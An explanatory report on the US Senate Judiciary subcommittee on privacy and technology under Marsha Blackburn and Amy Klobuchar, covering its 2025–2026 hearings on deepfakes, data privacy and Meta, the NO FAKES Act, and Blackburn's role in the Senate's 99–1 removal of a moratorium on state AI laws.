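# The US Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law under Marsha Blackburn and Amy Klobuchar

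## The subcommittee, its leaders and its hearings

The Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law is part of the US Senate Judiciary Committee. Its subjects include what companies may do with personal data, how online platforms treat children and, since 2023, what rules should govern artificial intelligence. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, chairs it in the 119th Congress, which runs from January 2025 to January 2027. Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat from Minnesota, is its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.

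Both senators have played a large part in federal disputes over AI, but they did much of that work outside the subcommittee, as sponsors of bills or members of other committees. Neither will lead the subcommittee in the next Congress. Blackburn won Tennessee's election for governor in November 2026 and takes office in January (Skinner, *Marsha Blackburn Senate exit*, 2026). Klobuchar won Minnesota's election for governor (CBS News, *Governor-elect Amy Klobuchar indicates she'll appoint her temporary U.S. Senate successor*, 2026).

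### Powers and membership

A subcommittee works mainly through hearings. The chair picks a subject, and witnesses swear an oath and usually speak for five minutes each. Senators then question them and can send more questions in writing afterwards. The Government Publishing Office prints the official record, which contains the transcript, the written statements and any letters the members submit.

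The panel cannot pass a law. A bill ordinarily needs a vote in the full Judiciary Committee, at a meeting called a markup, where members can amend it. It then has to pass the Senate and the House and go to the president. In May 2025, the panel held a hearing on the NO FAKES Act, a bill to protect people's voices and likenesses from AI copying. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), the printed record of that hearing, shows Senator Chris Coons of Delaware asking how the sponsors can win more support and "push to a Full Committee markup".

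The subcommittee was created in 2011, with Al Franken, also of Minnesota, as its first chair. It later lapsed, and Dick Durbin, then chairman of the full committee, revived it in 2021, according to his office's *Durbin, Grassley Announce Subcommittees and Subcommittee Chairs and Ranking Members* (2021).

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Protecting the Virtual You* (2026), the record of a July 2025 hearing, lists the subcommittee's eleven members in 2025. The Republicans were Blackburn, Lindsey Graham, John Cornyn, Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Ashley Moody. The Democrats were Klobuchar, Chris Coons, Richard Blumenthal, Alex Padilla and Adam Schiff. Attendance was uneven. Only three senators came to the July hearing, and for much of it Blackburn and Klobuchar were the only senators there to question the five witnesses.

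The two leaders hold several other posts that bear on AI:

- On the Judiciary Committee, Blackburn also sits on the subcommittee for intellectual property and Klobuchar on the one for antitrust. Both belong to the crime and counterterrorism subcommittee, which Hawley chairs. These assignments come from the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Durbin Announce Senate Judiciary Subcommittee Assignments for the 119th Congress*.
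- On the Commerce Committee, Blackburn chairs a second privacy panel, the Subcommittee on Consumer Protection, Technology, and Data Privacy, and Klobuchar is a member of it. Both also sit on the telecommunications subcommittee, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Cantwell Announce Commerce Subcommittee Rosters for 119th Congress*.

The Commerce seats matter because recent proposals for a national privacy law have come mostly from that committee, as Klobuchar noted in July 2025. The Judiciary panel can examine the subject at length and still have little control over the resulting bill. The overlap also makes the two bodies easy to confuse, since "Blackburn's privacy subcommittee" could mean either.

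### From licensing AI to protecting likenesses

In the previous Congress, Blumenthal chaired the panel with Hawley as ranking member, and the two made AI its main subject. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told them that the government should license the most capable AI models. Two months later Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell testified about the dangers of advanced AI. That September Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation that called for an independent body to license developers of advanced models and for a right to sue AI companies over harm. Congress did not enact it. Hearings in 2024 covered journalism, election deepfakes and the accounts of people who had worked inside AI companies.

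Under Blackburn, the subcommittee's work on AI has focused on harm to particular people, such as a singer whose voice someone has cloned. No known hearing during her time as chair has been about licensing. Blumenthal and Hawley remained members, but Hawley now pursues technology companies largely through the crime subcommittee.

### Deepfakes, preemption and two recent laws

A deepfake is realistic audio, images or video, made or altered with AI, that shows a person saying or doing something they did not. Klobuchar told the panel in May 2025 that a few seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice, and that the FBI had just warned of scammers using cloned voices of its agents.

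Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Congress can set a floor, which leaves states free to add stricter protections, or a ceiling, which does not.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, whether or not AI made the images. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of notice. Klobuchar sponsored the bill with Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, but it was not a subcommittee bill.

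Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which Governor Bill Lee signed in March 2024, forbids using AI to copy a person's voice or likeness without consent. The state already protected names and likenesses, and the new law added voices, a concern for Nashville's recording business. A broad federal preemption clause could override state laws like this one, which helps explain Blackburn's interest in preemption.

### The calendar

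The subcommittee held at least five hearings under Blackburn between January 2025 and early December 2026.

| Date | Subject | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 21 May 2025 | AI-generated deepfakes | The whole subject |
| 30 July 2025 | A national data privacy law | Training data and pricing |
| 9 September 2025 | Meta's research on child safety | Chatbots, as a side issue |
| 10 February 2026 | Phone companies and the special counsel Jack Smith | Not part of the stated subject |
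| 13 May 2026 | Court verdicts against social media companies | Not part of the stated subject |

### Data privacy, 30 July 2025

Blackburn presented the July hearing as the first of a series on what she calls the "virtual you", a person's data and identity online. The United States has no general federal privacy law, though about twenty states have passed their own. The last serious attempt at a federal law, the American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in both chambers, according to *US Senate subcommittee explores core principles for federal privacy framework*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

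All five witnesses wanted Congress to act, but they disagreed over what should happen to the state laws. Paul Martino, who spoke for a coalition of retailers and other consumer-facing businesses, wanted a single national law, pointing out that a person can drive from Washington into Maryland or Virginia in twenty minutes and have different privacy rights on arrival. Kate Goodloe of the Business Software Alliance, whose members sell software to other companies, also wanted uniform rules, but said they should not weaken existing state protections. Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute, a think tank, argued that the broader the federal law, the more preemption it needs.

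Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a nonprofit, asked for a federal floor. So did Samuel Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) until that January. Levine recalled that before the financial crisis, federal banking regulators had tried to block efforts by state attorneys general to stop subprime mortgages. As a current example of what a ceiling could block, Schiff cited a California law that from January 2026 would let residents use one web page to ask more than 500 data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, to delete their data.

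Butler's own organization had graded the state privacy laws and given eight of them an F and none an A, which complicates the case for leaving privacy to the states. But the grades support a strong federal minimum more than a ceiling on what states can require. A ceiling works only if Congress keeps its law up to date, and Congress has moved slowly on privacy. Klobuchar had introduced a comprehensive privacy bill in 2019, and Blackburn had worked on one in the House more than a decade before the hearing. Blackburn still favors a national standard that preempts state laws, if it is flexible enough for new technology. This is compatible with her opposition earlier that month to a moratorium on state AI laws, since the moratorium would have restricted the states with no comparable federal protection in place.

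Blackburn asked how a federal privacy law could be strict and still leave room for new technology. Goodloe answered that much of the data used to train AI systems, such as weather records, is not about people, and that a privacy law matters for the systems that do process personal data. Thayer agreed, and wanted companies to tell people whether their data would be used to train AI systems and to let them refuse.

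The livelier exchange was about surveillance pricing, the use of data about individual customers to set the price each one sees. Levine said that consultants were selling companies AI tools for this, and cited a call in which Delta Air Lines executives had described a new approach to fares. Martino answered that an airline has few competitors, whereas a shopper can leave a store's app with one tap. When Blackburn asked for a show of hands on a ban, Thayer wanted a definition first and Martino pointed out that he had not raised his hand. Levine's evidence was suggestive but early, resting largely on the Delta call and initial results from an FTC study. Delta told senators within days that it did not use personal data to set individual fares.

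### Meta and virtual reality, 9 September 2025

Ten senators attended the September hearing, including Durbin and Charles Grassley, the chairman of the full committee. The two witnesses, both former researchers at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, accused the company of suppressing evidence that its virtual reality products harm children. Their testimony is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms* (2026).

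Jason Sattizahn, who worked at Meta from 2018 to 2024, described a study of headset users in Germany. The researchers found that underage children were receiving demands for sex acts and nude photographs, and Sattizahn said Meta told the researchers to erase the evidence. Lawyers monitored data collection and sometimes altered the findings in reports. Sattizahn said Meta tightened its control in 2021, when another employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed internal research on teenagers' mental health.

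Cayce Savage led research at Meta on young people in virtual reality. Meta bought the headset maker Oculus in 2014, but Savage said that no researcher worked full time on whether its software was safe for children until she took that job in 2022. She said abuse in a headset can feel worse than abuse on a screen because the device blocks out the real room, other users can surround a child's avatar, and their voices seem to come from beside or behind the child. Savage could not say what share of children experience such harm, because Meta had not let her study it.

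A Meta spokesperson called the allegations nonsense based on selectively leaked documents and denied any blanket ban on research with young people. The spokesperson said the company had approved nearly 180 studies in its virtual reality division since the start of 2022, some on youth safety. The number of approved studies does not rebut the specific charge about Germany, which concerns what happened to findings after researchers had made them.

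AI was a small part of the hearing. Blackburn and Blumenthal had written to Meta in April about chatbots that held sensual conversations with children, and Blackburn asked Sattizahn whether the company's policy surprised him. Sattizahn said no, but added that he had never worked on the chatbots. He based his answer on his work on Facebook's ranking algorithms, where engineers told him they did not examine the variables in their models so long as engagement went up. The senators' main demand was for the Kids Online Safety Act, a bill by Blackburn and Blumenthal that would require platforms to design their products to prevent harm to minors. The Senate had passed it 91 to 3 in the previous Congress, but the House had not taken it up.

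### The hearings of 2026

On 10 February 2026 the subcommittee held a hearing on how telephone companies responded to demands for Republican lawmakers' phone records from Jack Smith, the special counsel who had prosecuted Donald Trump. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Arctic Frost Accountability* (2026) confirms that the subcommittee itself held the hearing.

In May the panel returned to the subject of children and social media. The four witnesses in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *From the Courtroom to Congress* (2026) were a trial lawyer, a law professor and two mothers who each lost a child and now campaign for online safety.

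Several later Judiciary hearings on technology probably did not belong to Blackburn's subcommittee. Hawley's crime subcommittee held the one on AI and surveillance pricing on 4 August 2026, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Your Data, Their Profit* (2026). The committee's *Upcoming Hearings* also lists subcommittee hearings on Flock, a maker of AI surveillance cameras, in September and on the gaming platform Roblox in November, without naming the host. Hawley's subcommittee was probably the host of both, since it was already investigating the two companies, as shown by letters in his office's *Chairman Hawley Investigates AI-Powered Flock Cameras Amidst Privacy Concerns* (2026) and *Hawley, Durbin Launch Investigation into Child Sexual Abuse on Roblox* (2026).

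Of the five hearings that certainly were the privacy panel's, then, only the one on deepfakes was about AI from beginning to end.

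## The deepfakes hearing of 21 May 2025

President Trump had signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act two days before the hearing, and the sponsors of the NO FAKES Act wanted their bill to be next. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, the session began at 2:34 p.m. and lasted 78 minutes. Six senators attended: Blackburn, Klobuchar, Coons, Hawley, Moody and Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who belongs to the full committee but not the subcommittee. Two other committee hearings were under way, and senators came and went. Only Blackburn, Klobuchar, Coons and Hawley speak in the transcript. Blackburn, Klobuchar, Coons and Tillis had introduced the bill, and Tillis left a written statement.

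The bill would give people a property right over digital replicas (realistic computer-generated copies of their voice or likeness) and a way to make platforms remove unauthorized ones. In oral testimony, four of the five witnesses endorsed the bill, and the fifth, Justin Brookman of the product-testing nonprofit Consumer Reports, took no position on it.

### The witnesses

Martina McBride, a country singer who has sold more than 23 million albums, said that after thirty years in music she worried mainly about keeping her audience's trust, though lost income was a worry for younger artists. Fans had told her that "Independence Day", her song about domestic violence, helped them leave abusive homes, and she imagined a clone of her voice singing songs that excuse abuse. She also described a fan who sold their house and sent the money to an impostor they thought was her. McBride did not say that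 the impostor had used AI, and a law on copied voices and faces would not have covered the fraud if the impostor only typed messages.

Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the record labels' trade body, argued for the bill on practical grounds. A platform often cannot know what its users are about to upload. Under the bill, it would therefore have to take a replica down after a complaint and keep it down, so that victims do not have to send repeated notices. A platform that complied would face no liability, but the victim could sue if the platform's own employee posted the replica. Glazier added that the bill limits how long a contract can control a person's likeness and has special rules for minors. He listed Google, OpenAI and IBM among its supporters.

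The TAKE IT DOWN Act relies on criminal penalties and the FTC. Christen Price, a lawyer at the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, wanted victims to be able to sue as well, arguing that this would deter more people. The center represents survivors in lawsuits against pornography companies. In *Written Testimony*, Price (2025) also noted that if someone makes a deepfake of a child that is cruel but not sexual, the child has no way to make a website remove it.

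Brookman spoke mostly about fraud. He said the FTC, where he once worked, had about 1,200 people to cover the whole economy, down from about 1,700. He also said companies whose AI tools are easily abused should prevent that abuse or stop offering the tools freely to the public.

Suzana Carlos, head of music policy at YouTube, which Google owns, said the bill would spare platforms from having to follow inconsistent laws. YouTube already let anyone ask it to remove an AI copy of their voice or face. It was also testing "likeness ID", which scans participants' faces and voices and searches the site for matches. In written testimony reported by MarketBeat, Carlos said AI rules should not penalize companies for tools that have both permitted and non-permitted uses.

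Carlos and Brookman could probably agree about a tool that has only harmful uses. Voice cloning is harder because, as Brookman himself acknowledged, it has legitimate uses in film dubbing and narration. No senator asked them where to draw the line for tools with both harmful and legitimate uses.

### The voice-cloning study

The only original research at the hearing came from Consumer Reports, Brookman's organization. Its researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from publicly available audio, using six free or low-cost services. Brookman (2025) reports in *Statement of Justin Brookman* that they succeeded easily with four. Those four had no technical means of checking that the speaker had agreed, and asked only for a declaration, such as a ticked box, that the customer had the right to clone the voice. The other two made the customer speak a specific phrase first.

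| Service | Check of the speaker's consent | Account with only a name or email |
|---|---|---|
| ElevenLabs | Customer's declaration | No |
| Speechify | Customer's declaration | Yes |
| PlayHT | Customer's declaration | Yes |
| Lovo | Customer's declaration | Yes |
| Descript | Spoken phrase | Yes |
| Resemble AI | Spoken phrase | No |

The study, published in March 2025, is good evidence that a person with no special skill could clone a stranger's voice using well-known products. It does not give a rate for the industry, because Consumer Reports chose the six products to represent a range of practices. It also does not measure how often criminals use such services. Brookman had only stories about that, many of them from members whom Consumer Reports had asked about such calls. One came from a person with more than 60 years in law enforcement and intelligence who still fell for a call from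 a supposed nephew. The victims in these stories usually had no way to confirm that the voice was a clone.

Consumer Reports recommended that companies make each speaker read a unique script, collect credit card details so that investigators can trace fraudulent audio to a customer, watermark their tools' output, and block phrases common in scams. These measures apply before anyone makes a fake, whereas the takedown process that Glazier praised begins after someone has posted one. A scam call may never appear on a platform, which limits how much notice and takedown can help the grandparents whom several speakers mentioned.

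### Blackburn's 1,325 percent

Blackburn said that reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) involving generative AI had risen 1,325 percent from 2023 to 2024. NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, which collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation from the public and technology companies. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* lists 4,700 such reports involving generative AI in 2023 and 67,000 in 2024, which matches her figure.

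The increase, however, was in the number of reports, not the number of deepfakes or children harmed. NCMEC says that not all the reports concern AI-made images. A report can also qualify because a company found abuse images in the data it uses to train a model, or because someone exploited a child through chat. The starting figure was also low because NCMEC began tracking AI only in January 2023 and gave companies a way to flag AI-made files on its reporting form that October. Some of the increase is therefore probably due to better reporting.

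NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 1.5 million reports linked to AI in 2025, more than twenty times the total for 2024. But Amazon submitted over 1.1 million of them after scanning training data, and those contained nothing that could help identify an offender or a victim. NCMEC now excludes these reports and gives a total of more than 400,000, about six times the 2024 figure. More than 182,000 of the remaining reports involved people who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse material. In roughly 200,000 others, the reporting company had not given enough information to show how AI was used.

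Two smaller numbers measure the harm better. Between 2023 and 2025 NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-made, and they have identified more than 275 victims. Companies had flagged only about 11,000 files as AI-made over the same three years. Blackburn was right that the problem was growing fast, but her percentage is a poor measure of that growth.

Klobuchar said there were "about 20-some suicides a year" among young people whose intimate pictures had spread, a claim that is harder to support. NCMEC knew of at least 36 teenage boys who had killed themselves since 2021 after sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. That is fewer than ten a year. However, NCMEC can count only the cases it hears about, and Klobuchar may have meant a wider group.

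### Price's figures on deepfake pornography

Price told the panel that deepfake pornography rose 464 percent between 2022 and 2023, that 98 percent of deepfake videos were pornographic and that 99 percent of the people targeted were women. In her footnotes, she cited the *2023 State of Deepfakes*, a report by Home Security Heroes, later called Security Hero, for all three numbers. Euronews (2023) describes the publisher as a website that aims to protect people from online identity fraud. The website's analysts examined 95,820 videos, 85 channels and more than 100 websites.

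The growth figure of 464 percent is the weakest. Brookman's written testimony for the same hearing cited a different analysis, covered by *Wired* in October 2023, which found that 113,000 videos had been uploaded to the main deepfake pornography sites that year, 54 percent more than the year before. The two analyses may define growth differently, but the gap is large. Their totals also conflict, since Security Hero put the number of deepfake videos online in 2023 at 95,820, fewer than the other analysis found on a few sites in a single year. No senator raised the discrepancy.

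The 98 percent figure depends on where the analysts looked. *Online safety in NI*, a February 2026 check of the same statistics by the Northern Irish organization FactCheckNI, explains that they searched deepfake forums, dedicated deepfake sites and popular pornography sites. Such a search will find pornography but will tend to miss fake advertisements on Facebook, and it cannot find cloned voices in phone calls. The share of women among the victims looks more reliable, because a 2019 report by another security company, which used a similar method, found that all the pornographic deepfakes it analyzed showed women.

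Price's figure of about 300 million video views across the ten largest sites in 2023 may be too low. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (2024), an academic study of the most prominent site, found 43,000 sexual deepfake videos of 3,800 people there in November 2023, with more than 1.5 billion views in total. That total counts views since each video was posted, while Price's may cover one year. The site closed in May 2025 after a service provider withdrew its support.

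No newer count has replaced the one from 2023. FactCheckNI judged that the evidence supported the percentages, but it relied mainly on the Security Hero report itself and warned that the technology was changing quickly.

### The questions to YouTube

Carlos was the only witness from a technology company, and she faced the hardest questions. Hawley cited a *Forbes* report that YouTube had promoted more than 100 videos that showed off deepfake pornography and included lessons in making it. The videos had millions of views, and he asked why the company was earning money from them. Carlos said that YouTube's policies forbid such content, but that she worked on music policy and would have to follow up. She did not know how much YouTube had earned or whether a victim could claim any of it.

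Hawley then asked whether YouTube gave its data to Google for training AI models such as Gemini. Carlos said that it did, "in accordance with our agreements". When Hawley asked about music that an artist uploads, she gave the same answer and would not discuss particular contracts. Hawley concluded that users sign away their work when they accept the terms of service. Carlos never quite confirmed this, but she named no further consent that YouTube would need. Blackburn replied that this was why the NO FAKES Act existed. Her answer fit the deepfakes Hawley had raised better than it fit the training data, because a right over copies of one's voice does not by itself settle whether Google may train a model on one's songs.

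Blackburn asked whether YouTube takes hours or days to remove a replica after someone complains. Carlos had no figure and promised to send one, but the printed record lists no such answer. For comparison, the TAKE IT DOWN Act allows 48 hours for intimate images, and NCMEC says that in 2025 platforms took an average of 2.6 days to remove material after its notices about exploited children. Without a figure from YouTube, the senators could not judge whether the voluntary system that Carlos called a model for the bill was good.

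Coons, the bill's lead sponsor with Blackburn, himself raised the main free-speech objection, saying some critics feared that platforms would remove lawful material to avoid lawsuits. Carlos answered that the bill has exceptions for parody, satire and news, which had made YouTube comfortable with endorsing it. This only partly answers the objection, because the exceptions protect a parody if the dispute reaches a court, but a platform may remove it long before then to avoid being sued. A witness from a civil-liberties group would probably have pressed this point.

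### The written statements

The only outside statement in the printed record came from the Digital Media Association, which represents music streaming services. In its letter, included in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Addendum to The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2025), the association supports a federal right over digital replicas but asks for "critical revisions" to the bill. Carlos sits on the association's board, but her testimony differed from the letter.

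The association complained that the revised bill suited platforms built on users' uploads, such as YouTube, better than it suited the association's other members. The bill's safe harbor, which protected services from liability if they followed the rules, covered only material uploaded by users. Streaming services get most of their songs, tens of millions of them, from record labels and distributors, and say they cannot reliably tell which recordings contain an unauthorized replica. The association also objected that a music service with even a few user uploads would have to keep removed material from reappearing, while other kinds of service would have that duty only if they dealt mainly in user uploads.

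Two of its other requests concern free speech. It wanted a process for contesting a takedown in specific cases, and a narrower definition of a replica that covered only a realistic copy that a reasonable person would take for a particular individual. Nobody at the hearing discussed either change.

Public Citizen (2025), a consumer advocacy group, also wrote a statement for the hearing, although the printed record does not list it. The statement covers subjects that the witnesses barely touched, including fake evidence in court and labels for AI-made content, but never mentions the NO FAKES Act. It also discusses elections, which Klobuchar had left for "a different day" and another committee. Public Citizen said that half the states had laws against election deepfakes and two-thirds had banned deepfake pornography, and it urged Congress not to override such laws.

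### The moratorium

That warning was topical because House Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI into their budget bill. Two witnesses opposed the moratorium in their opening statements. Price said it would discourage AI companies from putting safety first, and later that it would signal to them that they could do as they liked in the meantime. Brookman called it "the wrong idea" because the states had led on privacy, self-driving cars and deepfakes.

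Klobuchar argued that companies that dislike a patchwork of state laws have a reason to help pass a federal law, and that a moratorium on state laws would take that reason away. She gave Tennessee's ELVIS Act as an example of a law the moratorium would stop.

Blackburn also cited the ELVIS Act, saying that Tennessee needed its protections and that "until we pass something that is federally preemptive" Congress could not call for a moratorium on such laws. Klobuchar called this an excellent statement, and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, listed it among the hearing's key moments. Blackburn's position was narrower than Brookman's or Public Citizen's, and it fits her support for a national privacy standard that preempts state laws. She described the ELVIS Act as a first generation of the NO FAKES Act, the bill before the panel, so that bill was her own candidate for the federal law that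 had to pass before any moratorium.

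## Blackburn and the moratorium on state AI laws

The House passed the moratorium on 22 May 2025, the day after Blackburn criticized it at the deepfakes hearing. She later agreed to a weaker version but withdrew her support after about a day. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

The House Energy and Commerce Committee wrote the original text of the moratorium, and Ted Cruz wrote the Senate version as chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee. Blackburn took part as an individual senator, and the privacy subcommittee had no formal part.

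### A ban inside a budget bill

Most bills can pass the Senate only after 60 of its 100 members vote to end debate. Budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills, limits debate in advance, so a simple majority is enough. Republicans, with 53 seats, used it for the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, Trump's package of tax and immigration measures. A ban on state AI laws would have needed at least seven votes from outside the party as a separate bill, but none as part of the budget bill. A Republican who disliked the ban would have to get it removed or vote against the president's main piece of legislation.

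The Byrd rule lets senators object to a provision in a reconciliation bill if it has no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. A flat ban on state AI laws looks like such a provision. The House put the ban in a section that gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems, but Nextgov's *House budget bill would put 10-year pause on state AI regulation* (2025) warned that it might still break Senate rules.

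The House passed its version by 215 votes to 214. It would have barred states and cities for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce, according to the law firm DLA Piper. It exempted laws that apply equally to AI and everything else, such as a general ban on fraud, and laws that make AI easier to deploy. Before the vote, Republicans also exempted state laws that impose criminal penalties, IAPP reported.

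That last exception would have let a state prosecute someone under an AI law, but not let a victim sue under one. Washington State, for example, lets a candidate sue over an election deepfake that has no disclosure, and a law of that kind would have been unenforceable.

Cruz turned the ban into a condition on federal money, which gave it a clearer connection to the budget. His first version would have barred states that regulate AI from a $42 billion broadband program. CFO Dive reported that on 21 June the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that the provision complied with the Byrd rule. A revision released in the following days applied the condition only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to The Star's *US Senate debates whether to adopt revised state AI regulation ban* (2025).

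In principle, a state could then have kept its AI laws by declining the new money. Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, doubted that states could freely decline it. In the committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*, she argued that the $500 million would belong to the older broadband program, so the commerce secretary could withhold a state's broadband funds until it accepted the new money.

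### The arguments over a pause

Supporters mainly objected to the patchwork of state rules. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote in *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* that more than 1,000 AI-related laws were "popping up" across the country, and that overregulation by the states would make it harder for American companies to compete with China. That figure may overstate the number of laws, since the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision* describes about 1,000 bills "enacted or pending", and most bills never become law.

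A better version of the argument is that a company selling nationwide may end up following one large state's rules everywhere, which gives a legislature such as California's power over people who cannot vote for it. Steve Daines, a Montana Republican, said he believed strongly in federalism but feared what California and New York were doing. Grassley compared AI to agriculture, where differing state rules obstruct trade, and was inclined to support the moratorium.

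The opponents' best point was that Congress had no federal rules to replace the state ones. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, called it irresponsible to restrict the states for ten years without federal rules in place. Seventeen Republican governors, including Tennessee's, asked congressional leaders on 27 June to drop the provision.

Cantwell listed state laws that the moratorium put at risk. Maine had just required companies to tell customers when they might mistake a chatbot for a person. Seventeen states, including Tennessee and Texas, let residents opt out of profiling, the automated prediction of things like their health or finances. Some of Cantwell's other examples are less convincing, such as a 1981 Arkansas law on automatic telephone dialers, which the moratorium would cover only if a court read "automated decision systems" very broadly.

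The patchwork argument supports a national standard, but the moratorium did not contain one. R Street answered that Congress could use the pause to develop one. But a pause would also have removed the industry's main reason to want a federal law, as Klobuchar had pointed out in May.

### The deal with Cruz

Blackburn said she was concerned that the moratorium would disable the ELVIS Act and state laws protecting children. Cruz said on 26 June that the text did not affect the ELVIS Act "in any way". That is hard to reconcile with the text, which barred states from imposing "civil liability" and other requirements on AI systems, because the ELVIS Act makes people liable for unauthorized copies.

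Republican Lindsey Graham said he wanted uniform rules but was watching whether Cruz and Blackburn could find a resolution, according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won’t Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming would probably side with Cruz if he was right about the ELVIS Act. Two other Republicans, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky, opposed the moratorium.

On Sunday 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz announced a deal under which the moratorium would last five years and exempt state laws on children's online safety and artists' likenesses. Axios (2025) reported that Blackburn said she was "pleased" with the change and dropped her plan to offer an amendment removing the provision.

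The new text exempted any "generally applicable law or regulation", such as laws on child sexual abuse material and on a person's "name, image, voice, or likeness". But the exemption covered only laws that may address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden" to "reasonably effectuate the broader underlying purpose" of the law.

### Would the ELVIS Act have survived?

If the compromise had become law and Tennessee had taken the money, the ELVIS Act would have fallen under one of the listed examples because it protects voices and likenesses. Whether it would also have had to pass the burden test depends on which items the test grammatically applies to. The test follows "a body of common law", meaning rules that judges have developed through their decisions. If it applied only to that item, the ELVIS Act would have been safe.

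Arnold and Bullock (2025), in *The AI Moratorium*, a legal analysis published on the evening of the deal, thought the test applied to the whole list. They relied partly on a comma that separates the test from the items before it. (Cantwell's press release omits that comma, perhaps by mistake.) Their better argument was that common law is general by nature and unlikely to burden AI more than anything else, so a test that applied only to common law would have little effect.

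If the test did apply, the ELVIS Act would probably have failed it, because the act is aimed almost entirely at AI systems and what they produce, and AI companies would carry nearly all of the burden. Tennessee's older protection for names and photographs would have had a better chance of passing, because it restricts an ordinary advertiser as much as an AI company.

Tennessee could have replied that a law against AI voice cloning has to burden voice-cloning tools, and that a burden no heavier than the law's purpose requires is not "undue". It would still have had to show that the burden was not "disproportionate". Arnold and Bullock also expected that any company facing enforcement could sue to block that enforcement. The ELVIS Act would therefore probably have lost some of its force, and Tennessee would have had to go through a lawsuit even if it won.

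R Street thought critics were exaggerating. It saw the examples as merely clarifying an existing exemption, and thought states were more likely to abuse that exemption by disguising AI rules as general laws. R Street may be right about the states, but that does not explain what the burden test was for.

### Withdrawal and vote

Opposition to the deal formed within hours. A coalition of more than 130 organizations said the new wording endangered the child safety laws it was supposed to exempt, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*. In a statement that the committee's Democrats also circulated, songwriters said any moratorium would weaken protections for creators, the group Blackburn had negotiated for.

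Blackburn withdrew on Monday 30 June. In a statement printed in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025), she called the language unacceptable "to those who need these protections the most". She said Congress could not block the states until it had passed its own preemptive laws, such as the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy framework. That evening she submitted an amendment to strike the provision, together with Cantwell, Republican Susan Collins of Maine, and Democrat Edward Markey of Massachusetts.

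The Senate voted at about 4:30 on Tuesday morning. In her floor speech, Blackburn said that Congress had shown it "cannot legislate on emerging technology", while the states had passed laws. Cruz withdrew the compromise, blaming "outside interests" for its collapse, so senators were voting on the ten-year version. He suggested a voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Axios reported that Blackburn asked for a recorded vote. Thom Tillis cast the only vote to keep the moratorium. He also sponsored the NO FAKES Act, so a senator could evidently want federal protection against deepfakes without wanting to protect state AI laws.

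### What 99–1 measures

The vote count overstates how many senators firmly opposed the moratorium. Cruz voted to strike the provision he had written, as did Grassley and Lummis, who had leaned toward the moratorium days earlier. By then the provision was certain to fail, and voting for it would have antagonized governors and parents' groups without saving it. Cruz said that many of his colleagues would have preferred not to vote on it.

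If the deal had held, senators' public positions suggest that the vote would have been close. Cruz, however, said the deal could have "passed easily", according to PBS. The Democrats and the independents who sit with them had 47 votes. If all of them had voted to strike the moratorium, along with Collins, Hawley and Paul, the result would have been 50 to 50, and an amendment fails on a tie. Blackburn's vote would have made 51. This count assumes that the other 50 would all have voted to strike, and it leaves out Republicans who had not taken a public position. But it suggests that the moratorium was in danger with or without her, and that she may have been the deciding vote.

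Blackburn's position also influenced other senators. Graham had left the question to her and Cruz, and Lummis's support depended on the ELVIS Act being safe. If Blackburn had backed a deal, such senators would have taken the problem as solved. Once she said it was not, they had little reason to defend the provision.

The pressure on Blackburn came from outside the Senate. Her governor had signed the letter against the moratorium, and state attorneys general also opposed it. She accepted the deal on Sunday but abandoned it after the groups she wanted to protect rejected it. A vote was likely whatever she did, because Cantwell had filed an amendment to strike the provision and Hawley and Blumenthal had been planning another. Governors, attorneys general and advocacy groups had done much to make that vote very close, and Blackburn's withdrawal from the deal probably made it lopsided.

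### Blackburn's federal rulebook

The administration then tried to act without Congress. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the federal broadband money, a condition similar to the one Cruz had used. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force would have to persuade judges that existing federal law overrides the state laws it challenges.

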